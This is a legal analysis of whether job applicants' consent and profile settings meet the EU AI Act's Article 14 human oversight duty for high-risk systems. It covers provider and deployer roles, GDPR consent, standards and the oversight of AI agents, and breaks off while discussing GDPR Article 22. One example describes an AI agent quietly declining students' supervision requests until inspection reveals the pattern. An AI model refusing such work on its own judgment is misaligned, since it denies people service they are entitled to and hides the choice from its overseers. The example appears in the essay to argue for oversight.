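# Whether user consent and control satisfy human oversight requirements for high-risk AI

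## High-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and who is involved

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. Some services cite the role of the people they assess as evidence that they meet this requirement. In a job-matching service, for example, applicants open an account, choose which data to share, edit their profile, and can withdraw at any time. The service compares each profile with a vacancy and sends the employer a fit score labelled "advisory", and the employer decides whom to hire. The maker of the service says that these features amount to human oversight because the applicants agreed to the assessment and control what goes into it, and a human makes the decision.

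The Act gives particular duties to particular parties, and it is far from obvious that an applicant with a settings page is one of those parties. The claim that user control counts as human oversight still has some plausibility, because the applicant can change the data behind the score and the employer can ignore the score.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council (the governments of the member states) revised the proposal, and the EU's Official Journal published the final text on 12 July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the new rules is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The European Commission's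 *AI Act* overview gives a hiring decision as its first example.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the heaviest duties of any systems the Act permits. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties, and most AI is subject to almost none. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a guide in the National Law Review. Companies therefore need to know whether a system is high-risk and, if it is, who is responsible for each duty.

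### Two routes to high-risk status

Under *Article 6*, on the European Commission's website, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions based on Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws that cover things like medical devices, toys and lifts. First, the system must be a product under one of those laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body, before the product goes on sale.

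The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also moved machinery into a separate part of Annex I, and the machinery rules will have to incorporate the Act's requirements. These changes do not affect a job-matching website, which is neither a regulated product nor part of one.

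The other route is Annex III, which goes by use. The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition where the law allows them
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic or the electricity supply
- education and vocational training, including admissions, grading and the detection of cheating in tests
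- employment, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers
- essential services, such as welfare benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, including lie detectors and estimates of the risk that someone will offend
- migration, asylum and border control, including help with examining visa and asylum applications
- the administration of justice and democratic processes, including tools that help judges apply the law and systems meant to sway voters

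Job matching belongs to the employment area of Annex III. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A service that gives an employer a fit score is evaluating a candidate, so on a plain reading it falls under Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never systems that profile people.

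The European Commission's examples for employment include a matching tool similar to this service. It scores candidates or sorts them into categories such as "high fit" and "low fit" for recruiters, who can override it. The Commission classes that tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. It puts a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and shows the results to nobody else, outside the recruitment category. The two tools could run on much the same software, but they differ in who starts the process and who sees the output.

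Classification under the Act depends on a system's "intended purpose". *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional material. If a provider markets a product to employers as a way to find the best candidates, that marketing is therefore strong evidence that the product is high-risk.

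### Provider, deployer and affected person

Article 3 also defines the parties. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act calls both "operators", along with product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors.

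That list does not include the person whom the system assesses. *Recital 13*, on the European Commission's website, notes that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. The Act mentions "affected persons" in places, but Article 3 does not define them. *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian telecoms and media regulator RTR, describes them as people who are subject to the use of a system or otherwise affected by it, and explicitly says that they are not actors in the Act's sense.

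In the job-matching case, the maker of the service is the provider, and the employer who consults the score when choosing whom to hire is the natural candidate for deployer. The applicants are affected persons. Logging in and pressing buttons does not make them deployers, because they do not use the scoring system under their own authority. They have no say over whether an employer scores candidates or what the employer does with the result. They also do not fit RTR's description of the deployer as the party that decides whether and how to use the system and is responsible for that use.

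In practice, one organisation can hold several roles at once. If the service runs the matching itself and sends employers only a number, it may be a deployer as well as the provider, and the employer's role becomes harder to determine. An employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, as RTR explains, and so does one that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on those duties even though it did not build the chatbot.

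### What "user" used to mean

Older documents about the Act call the deployer the "user", which makes the roles easy to confuse. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) did not use the word "deployer". It defined a user as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity, which is almost word for word the final definition of a deployer. The "user" of a hiring tool was therefore the employer, not the applicant, regardless of how many settings the applicant had.

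In a post for the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Yesiltuna (2026) traces the change from "user" to "deployer" to the European Parliament. The Council's version kept "user". One justification in the legislative records was that the AI community says "deployer", and that "user" would clash with other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Yesiltuna finds this accurate but incomplete. The GDPR does not define "user" and mentions the word only three times, in its recitals. The risk of confusion was more serious with product laws, such as the rules on medical devices, which have their own definition of "user".

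Lawmakers considered defining the people affected by AI systems, but none of the proposed terms made it into the Act's final list of definitions. Parliament's environment and health committee wanted to define "end recipients", because a doctor and a patient are in very different positions towards the same medical system. Other proposals would have added an "AI subject" or an "affected person". RTR notes that the word "user" still appears in scattered places in the Act, but without a legal meaning of its own.

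The old vocabulary still causes confusion because drafts remain online. Algolia's *Article 14*, a copy of the human oversight article on a site under the search company's name, uses draft wording that describes some oversight measures as "appropriate to be implemented by the user". Two paragraphs later, it switches to "deployer". A reader with the job-matching service in mind could easily conclude that the applicant's privacy settings meet the requirement, but in the final Act that phrase refers to the deployer. Likewise, "user oversight" in commentary from 2021 to 2023 nearly always means oversight by the organisation that uses the system, rather than by the person affected by it.

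### When the duties start

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended Article 113 to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the job-matching service, and until 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The delay covers the classification rules, the requirements for the systems (including Article 14 on human oversight), and the duties of providers and deployers.

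The lawmakers' reason was that member states were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules, and that the technical standards were late too. A system that conforms to these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore do not yet have an official technical benchmark for human oversight.

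The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. However, a sizeable exception covers systems already on the market. If the job-matching service launches before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the Omnibus recitals, the exception applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers new copies of an unchanged design. The recitals don't clearly distinguish a routine update from a significant change, which could lead to disputes over software that its maker keeps retraining. The exception is more limited for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a public employment agency could not rely on an old design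 indefinitely.

Other rules already bind the service. The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, and the GDPR governs the applicants' data regardless of the AI Act's timetable. But no court or regulator has enforced Article 14, and none can before December 2027, so there is no ruling on whether consent and a settings page satisfy it. For now, arguments on either side have to rely on the text of the Act, the Commission's guidance (its guidelines on classification were still a draft in late November 2026), related law and evidence about how people behave.

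### Three separate questions

The maker's claim that its features "amount to human oversight" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Calling a system "advisory" is an attempt to show that its score matters too little to make the system high-risk. Having a human in the process does not make that case either. Under Legal 500's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, and meeting it does not take a system out of the category.

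The applicant, someone at the employer, or someone at the service could oversee the system. Using consent and profile settings as the means of oversight would give that role to the applicant. The three differ in what they can see and what they can stop. An applicant sees one profile, but a fault in the scoring may show up only across hundreds of profiles.

Whether the oversight works depends on what recruiters actually do with the scores, which cannot be determined from the wording on the label. An employer may be free to ignore a faulty score and still never do so, because nothing about the score looks wrong.

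## What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The July 2026 amendments postponed this duty but did not change its wording.

A natural person is a human being, so having a second AI model check the first one's scores is not enough. Because the paragraph covers the period of use, a provider also can't rely on pre-launch tests alone. The word "effectively" is harder to apply, since the Act sets no threshold for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, which inspectors can check against standards and quality thresholds. An inspector can confirm that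 a recruiter has an override button, but that doesn't establish whether the recruiter would notice a bad score.

### The aim, and two kinds of measure

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. In the job-matching service, one such risk is that the score puts older applicants at a disadvantage. A foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter ignores the instructions and rejects everyone below a certain score without opening their applications. Making applicants feel in control without reducing these risks does not serve the aim of Article 14.

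An overseer needs an analysis of the risks to know what to look for. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the same three interests that Article 14 protects. The Spanish AI supervision agency's guide to Article 14 therefore treats risk management as a precondition for oversight (AESIA, 2025). The guide is one of the few detailed official readings of the article, though it is not legally binding.

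Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that shows which parts of a profile raised or lowered the score. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a second recruiter rereads a sample of rejected applications. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market, so it cannot tell employers to "ensure human oversight" and leave them to work out how.

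This paragraph does not specify who has to operate a built-in measure, so the maker of the job-matching service could in principle use a settings page for applicants as one. The maker's difficulty is with paragraph 4, which describes what the overseers must be able to do.

### The five abilities

The provider must supply the system to the deployer in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

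- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
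- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow oversight measures to vary somewhat between systems. A stop button matters more in a machine that moves than in a website that produces scores, although an employer using such a website still needs a way to suspend scoring when something goes wrong.

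An "advisory" label addresses only part of one of the five abilities, (d), by making clear that the recruiter may disregard the score. It does not explain what the score means or how often it is wrong, and it does not help anyone detect that the system has started to misread foreign qualifications. Article 14 clearly covers advisory systems, since point (b) identifies over-reliance as a particular risk of systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

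AESIA suggests a way to test for over-reliance. The provider adds a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff catch them. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause harm. An employer could use the same method with made-up applicants, some of whom have obviously wrong scores. A recruiter who accepts every score has the formal power to override the system but is not using it.

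Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is considerable because police and border authorities are obvious users of these systems.

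### What deployers must do

The deployer's main oversight duty is in *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who are competent, trained and authorised to do it, and to support them. Deployers must meet all of these conditions. A junior recruiter may understand the score but lack the authority to set it aside without a manager's permission. If the employer also gives that recruiter a thousand scores to check in an afternoon, they lack support as well.

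An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often cite an organisational chart as evidence that they comply with this paragraph. A chart may show who the overseer is, but it is poor evidence that this person has the training and power to do the job.

Other duties connect the provider's design to the deployer's use of the system. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, according to SAIG's guide to Article 14. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows those instructions (Article 26(1)) and must monitor the system on the basis of them (Article 26(5)). It must also suspend use when risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE, a German association for electrical and information technology.

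How much this requires is disputed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must design oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but that deployers don't clearly have to implement them. In the paper's view, the general duty to follow instructions may not cover setting up a complex oversight process, and Article 26(5) requires only passive observation and suspension.

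This seems too pessimistic for ordinary systems. If the instructions for the job-matching service tell employers to reread a sample of rejected applications, an employer that never does so is hardly using the service according to its instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which presupposes that it implements them. VDE also counts implementation as one of the deployer's tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger point about vague instructions, because a deployer's duties depend heavily on what the provider wrote, and a provider that wants to sell its product has little reason to write demanding instructions.

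### Deciding and supervising

A person can make a decision without overseeing the system, so the maker of the job-matching service does not show that there is human oversight by arguing that a human makes the decision.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two human roles by what would happen without the person. The role is "constitutive" if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, and "corrective" if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. The usual terms for these roles are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but people use them so loosely that Baum and Laux prefer to define the roles by cause and effect.

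Their clearest example comes from a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, a computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Level 6 is one step further towards automation on the scale, but it gives the human a different kind of role, because if the human falls asleep, the level 5 system does nothing while the level 6 system acts anyway.

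On this account, a human overseer is someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system's operation and intervene in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 requires a corrective role and the real capacity to perform it. A person who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without thinking, is not an overseer. They add that a good supervisor who steps in occasionally may protect people better than an approver who looks at every case.

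The taxonomy is a general proposal, not an interpretation of the Act, and Article 14 doesn't fit it perfectly. The two-person check in paragraph 5 is a gate, because the deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. Points (b) and (d) of paragraph 4 also seem to describe a person who receives a recommendation and then decides, which is a constitutive role in the final decision. So a decision-maker can also be an overseer. The cautious conclusion is that Article 14 requires the capacity to supervise, and that the power to decide is not by itself evidence of that capacity.

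Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who has to keep a process moving may lose the critical distance needed to question it, and may have conflicts of interest. They suggest adding further layers of oversight, with someone independent who reviews patterns across many decisions. They also suggest designing the system to show where the decision-maker's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. In the hiring case, recruiters could deal with individual scores while someone outside the hiring team checks how the scores affect different groups of applicants.

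### Can the affected person be the overseer?

Article 14 does not require an overseer to be an employee or expressly exclude the people a system assesses. An applicant is a natural person, as the article requires, so the case against treating applicants as overseers depends on the article's other wording.

Article 14(4) concerns people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for assigning it. The employer has not assigned oversight to applicants who simply open an account. If its terms of service named every applicant as overseer of their own score, the employer would have to ensure that each applicant had the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is unrealistic for people who may use the service once.

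The biggest obstacle is that applicants lack the authority an overseer needs. The Act does not define this authority, but points (d) and (e) indicate that it includes setting outputs aside and halting the system. Applicants can end their own assessments by withdrawing their profiles. They cannot tell a recruiter to disregard a score, nor can they suspend the scoring of other applicants when they suspect a fault. The employer has these powers, and the settings page does not transfer them to applicants.

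The phrase "provided to the deployer" also suggests that giving applicants control over settings does not satisfy Article 14. The provider must supply the system to the deployer in a form that makes oversight possible. A settings page goes from the provider to the applicant, and the employer, as deployer, may never see it. This argument is weaker when the service is also a deployer, because the provider and the deployer are the same company. Even so, that company would have to assign oversight to people with authority over the system, which applicants do not have.

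Under the causal test, an applicant may have both constitutive and corrective influence on their own score. The influence is constitutive if the system cannot produce a score without the applicant's profile, and corrective if the applicant can withdraw to stop scoring that has already started. But the applicant does not meet Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, because they have had no systematic preparation and cannot monitor how the system operates. The applicant's influence also depends on which process is considered, since one withdrawal changes very little in the ranking of all candidates for a vacancy.

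An applicant has an incentive to report a fault only if it lowers their score. But oversight under Article 14(2) has to protect everyone whose rights the system puts at risk, including those competing with an applicant who benefits from an error.

### A device that a patient operates at home

The rules fit less well when the person using a high-risk system is also the person it affects. An example is an insulin pump that uses AI to calculate doses. The pump is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The patient operates the pump and is harmed if the dose is wrong.

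A patient at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A clinic that supplies pumps and monitors its patients could be one. But if a patient buys the pump privately and manages it alone, there may be no deployer, and so nobody with a duty under Article 26(2) to assign, train or support an overseer.

The provider's duty remains. Paragraph 1 requires that natural persons can oversee the system, without mentioning a deployer, and paragraph 3 allows the provider to rely on built-in measures alone. Read literally, paragraph 4 describes the five abilities only for systems provided to a deployer, so a patient without a clinic would have no claim to them. That would give the least protection to the people with the least professional help, contrary to the aim in paragraph 2. The text does not settle the matter, but it makes more sense to read the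 article as requiring the provider to give the patient these abilities as far as is appropriate, for example through clear dose displays, alarms, dose limits and a way to stop the pump.

AESIA uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two running examples, but it avoids this problem by including a doctor. The pump proposes a dose, and the patient administers it only after the doctor has validated or adjusted it based on the patient's blood values. The patient receives plain-language explanations, learns how to use the pump and can raise alerts. These measures contribute to safety, but the doctor is responsible for checking the system.

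That arrangement suits a pump that proposes a dose now and then. A pump that adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes could not wait for a doctor each time. The doctor could review its records every week and change its settings. Baum and Laux call this "asynchronous" oversight, which corrects the system's future behaviour but comes too late for doses already given. If the pump fails at night, only the patient is there to stop it. Baum and Laux's example of someone with two roles is the driver of an autonomous car, who chooses the destination and can take over if the car malfunctions. A trained patient with a pump is in a similar position.

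The patient is therefore a plausible overseer, at least for immediate dangers. Patients can oversee the pump because they operate it, see what it does and can switch it off, not because it affects them. This doesn't help the maker of the job-matching service much, because although the service affects the applicant, the employer receives the output and decides what to do with it.

### Official guidance and the missing standard

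In AESIA's other example, which is closer to hiring, a system analyses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount. A public official must examine each proposal and set the final amount. The families are entitled to explanations in natural language of why they received a certain sum, why the authority refused their application, and under what conditions it would have succeeded. The guide makes the official responsible for validating the system's proposals and does not suggest that a family could take over this role by correcting its own data.

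AESIA and Baum and Laux seem to disagree about whether a human should be in the loop or on the loop, partly because they define "on the loop" differently. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, so that a person validates each action, and it is wary of a human on the loop. It uses "on the loop" for a person who can reverse an action only after the system has carried it out. Baum and Laux also include a person who watches in real time and can intervene before the output takes effect. Otherwise, they differ in emphasis, with AESIA worrying about harm that is difficult to reverse and Baum and Laux about approval that has become a routine click. Both concerns apply to hiring, where a rejected applicant may never learn that a person hardly looked at the application.

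The guide also recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. An employer could use these records to find out how often recruiters depart from the scores. If recruiters never departed from them over thousands of applicants, that would be a warning sign, although it wouldn't prove that any individual decision was wrong.

Harmonised standards should provide more authoritative technical detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, the standard carries a presumption of conformity, which puts the burden of proof on the authorities. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, listing human oversight and quality management separately.

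EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date the standard starts to apply. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. Compliance with EN 18286 therefore does not by itself show that a provider meets Article 14.

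The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). AESIA's guide refers readers to Part 1 of the series for human oversight, but this is out of date because the DIN draft of Part 1 now covers only logging. Part 3 is primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement on the British standards body's website, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

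The DIN draft's table of contents refers throughout to "designated persons" and includes a section on reviewing oversight assignments, so the draft evidently treats oversight as a job that must be assigned to someone. It divides measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. Other sections cover testing for automation bias and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The final version could differ, and a draft carries no presumption of conformity.

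### Oversight of AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Article 14 assumes a kind of control people may not have over AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking many actions on their own. An AI agent handling recruitment might filter candidates, choose tools to check their credentials and assess their likely performance, all with little human involvement.

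Paragraph 4 assumes that overseers can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt both. Agents can work faster than people can follow, several agents may interact, and people understand little of how agents reason. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, but some actions are irreversible. If an agent wrongly rejects a candidate who then takes another job, restoring the database won't undo the damage. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that a kill-switch works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it. This is a good objection to automatic shutdown but a weaker one to the stop button in Article 14, which a person can press for any reason, though someone still has to notice the problem in time.

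The objection does not exempt agents from the Act. If people cannot effectively oversee a high-risk agent, it presumably fails Article 14. In practice, however, checking every action would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, respond that much of the oversight should happen before the agent acts. The person in charge writes an agenda of rules, constraints and values, and sets out when the agent must hand a matter over to a human. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the agent's records and its justifications for its choices, and revises the agenda. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It might keep declining students' requests for supervision as low priority. No single refusal looks serious, but inspection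 can reveal the pattern and lead to a new rule.

They match this approach to Article 14(4). The ability to inspect the agent's behaviour corresponds to point (a), and the ability to express the agenda as reasons the agent can follow helps with interpretation under point (c). The ability to modify the agenda, together with tripwires and hand-overs to a human, supports points (d) and (e). They don't match anything to point (b), on automation bias, which is a gap because a person who reads long records of apparently sensible actions may come to trust them too much.

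Baum and colleagues concede that their approach could create an illusion of control, because an organisation could write an agenda and hold regular inspections without changing anything the agent does. They think their conditions make such cases easier to recognise but do not prevent them. They say the record of agents already in use suggests that these conditions are not yet met, and that organisations should defer high-risk deployments until they are. Their reply therefore defends Article 14 as a standard that agents could meet in principle, while accepting much of the criticism of current agents.

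Anticipatory oversight may be the best argument for treating an applicant's settings as oversight, because an applicant who decides in advance which data the service may use is setting limits before the system runs. But in Baum and Laux's account, the person who sets the limits must be able to inspect how the system then behaves and revise them accordingly. Applicants can change their settings but cannot inspect how the service scores the people they compete with. Baum and colleagues assign writing and revising the agenda to the deployer. The role of the student whose requests the agent declined is to demand an explanation from the person in charge, and a rejected applicant is in much the same position.

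## Whether a person's consent can stand in for oversight

Even if applicants cannot oversee the job-matching service, its maker can still argue that they need less protection from the assessment because they agreed to it. If this argument holds, their agreement makes the assessment acceptable no matter who supervises the system.

### What valid consent requires

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or other clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. For consent to be informed, applicants must know at least who is processing their data and for what purposes.

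Article 7 adds duties for the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, such as terms of service, it must keep the request clearly separate and use plain language. People can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

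Article 7(4) also casts doubt on consent when a company makes it a condition of a service that doesn't need the data. If the job-matching service refused to match applicants unless they let it train new models on their profiles, it would struggle to show that they agreed to the training freely. Agreement to the matching alone would not cover the training either, because consent has to be specific.

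Valid consent is one of six grounds for lawfully processing personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, as European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains. It does not release the controller from other duties under the GDPR, such as keeping data accurate and secure, and nothing in the GDPR suggests that it releases anyone from duties under a different law.

Applicants also give consent before the score exists, so consenting cannot catch errors in it. They can withdraw consent later, but that does not make the earlier processing unlawful or reverse a recruiter's decision to reject them because of a faulty score.

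### When an employer asks

Consent is freely given only if people have a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. According to the GDPR's recitals, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly when the controller is a public authority.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, applied this principle to employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. The Board considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because they can rarely refuse without fear of the consequences. It allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew films part of an office, and employees who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

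A job applicant has a real alternative to being scored only if they can apply for the same job without a score and have the same chance of getting it. An employer could let people apply without a score but still read their applications last. If the employer accepts applications only through the scoring service, people can either consent or not apply.

The maker may reply that applicants give their consent to the service, not to the employer, and can use another job site. This is a fair point about someone who posts a general profile on one of several competing sites, but it is much weaker when an employer requires applicants to use a particular service. The processing might still be lawful on another ground, such as necessity for a contract with the applicant, but then the maker can hardly cite consent as proof that applicants are in control.

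The same difficulty arises in other areas that Annex III covers, such as welfare benefits, asylum, policing and exams, where people usually cannot avoid dealing with the institution. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7(2) of the AI Act requires it to take into account any imbalance of power and whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome. So the inequality that makes consent unreliable is also a reason to classify a system as high-risk. If consent could replace oversight, it would work worst where people most need protection.

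### The case for counting consent

Autonomy is still a serious reason to give consent some weight, since adults normally decide for themselves which risks to accept. A job applicant may want an automated score because recruiters have overlooked their unusual career in the past. Requiring a recruiter to supervise the score for the applicant's own good can seem paternalistic, especially since the recruiter works for the employer and has less to lose from a mistake. Refusing consent also protects people earlier than an override can, because the system cannot give a wrong score to someone it never assesses.

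EU policy documents give this view some support. In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". Under human agency, the guidelines call for users to be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to the guidelines and connects human agency and oversight with human dignity and personal autonomy as well as human control.

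*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. It lists seven checks for human agency and oversight. One is whether users receive clear information about the use of AI and can give or withhold consent. Two others are whether users can set preferences and whether they can switch AI functions on or off. The maker of the job-matching service could pass all three, and could reasonably say that researchers regard its features as part of human agency and oversight.

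However, Buscemi and colleagues put these three checks under "user autonomy". They put the other four (manual override, supervision by human operators, organisational governance and audit trails) under separate headings. A service with an excellent consent screen but no way to override its scores would pass the consent check and fail the manual override check. They base the consent check on Article 7 of the GDPR, which they use as a practical reference and not as a source of extra duties under the AI Act. They also describe their breakdown of the requirements as one of several possible ones.

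All seven checks are what Buscemi and colleagues call "controls", which examine processes and safeguards rather than test how a system behaves. Passing them is therefore limited evidence that oversight is effective, whether the maker relies on consent or on an override button.

The 2019 guidelines also treat human agency and human oversight separately, discussing agency first and then illustrating oversight with arrangements such as a human in the loop. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Act's binding articles do not pair the two terms. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments would have made "human agency and oversight" a general principle in a separate article. In the final Act, the phrase appears in a recital, and Article 14 is titled just "Human oversight".

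The argument from autonomy is limited because applicants can accept a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of the other candidates. Applicants also cannot knowingly accept a fault that nobody has discovered yet. Someone still has to oversee the system after a person consents to its use, just as someone has to monitor the anaesthetic after a patient consents to an operation.

### Consent and oversight in real-world tests

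The AI Act's rules on testing address consent and oversight together. Providers may test Annex III systems on real people before putting them on the market, outside the test environments that authorities supervise. To do so, they must meet all the conditions listed in Article 60(4), as adopted in 2024.

Under point (i), participants must have given informed consent. Under point (j), the provider and any deployers involved must effectively oversee the test through people who are suitably qualified and have the necessary capacity, training and authority. Point (k) requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed and disregarded.

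To test the job-matching service on real applicants under these rules, its maker would need a consent form from each applicant and qualified people to oversee the test. Point (j) would be redundant if the applicants' consent already amounted to oversight.

Article 61 sets out what participants must know before they agree, including the test's aims and expected duration, their right to refuse or withdraw without detriment and without giving reasons, and how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard an output. So even people who have properly consented have to ask somebody else to correct the system. Recital 141 adds that consent to take part in a test is distinct from consent to data processing under the GDPR, so giving one does not automatically give the other.

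Under an exception for law enforcement, the police can run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people involved and that their data is deleted afterwards. The exception does not extend to point (j), so the Act requires oversight even for tests that do not need consent.

Tests involve unproven systems and call for more safeguards than ordinary use. Article 60, which covers such tests, does not show that the employer needs consent once the service is on the market, and the Act has no general rule that affected persons must consent to a high-risk system. But Article 14 requires oversight in ordinary use too, and Article 60 is relevant only to whether consent is a form of oversight. It would be odd if a trial lasting a few months needed qualified overseers while years of normal use needed only the consent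 of the people assessed.

### Consent to a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives the maker a stronger argument, because it allows consent to take the place of a human decision-maker. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions.

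There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Explicit consent is a stricter standard than ordinary consent and requires an express statement, such as a signed declaration.

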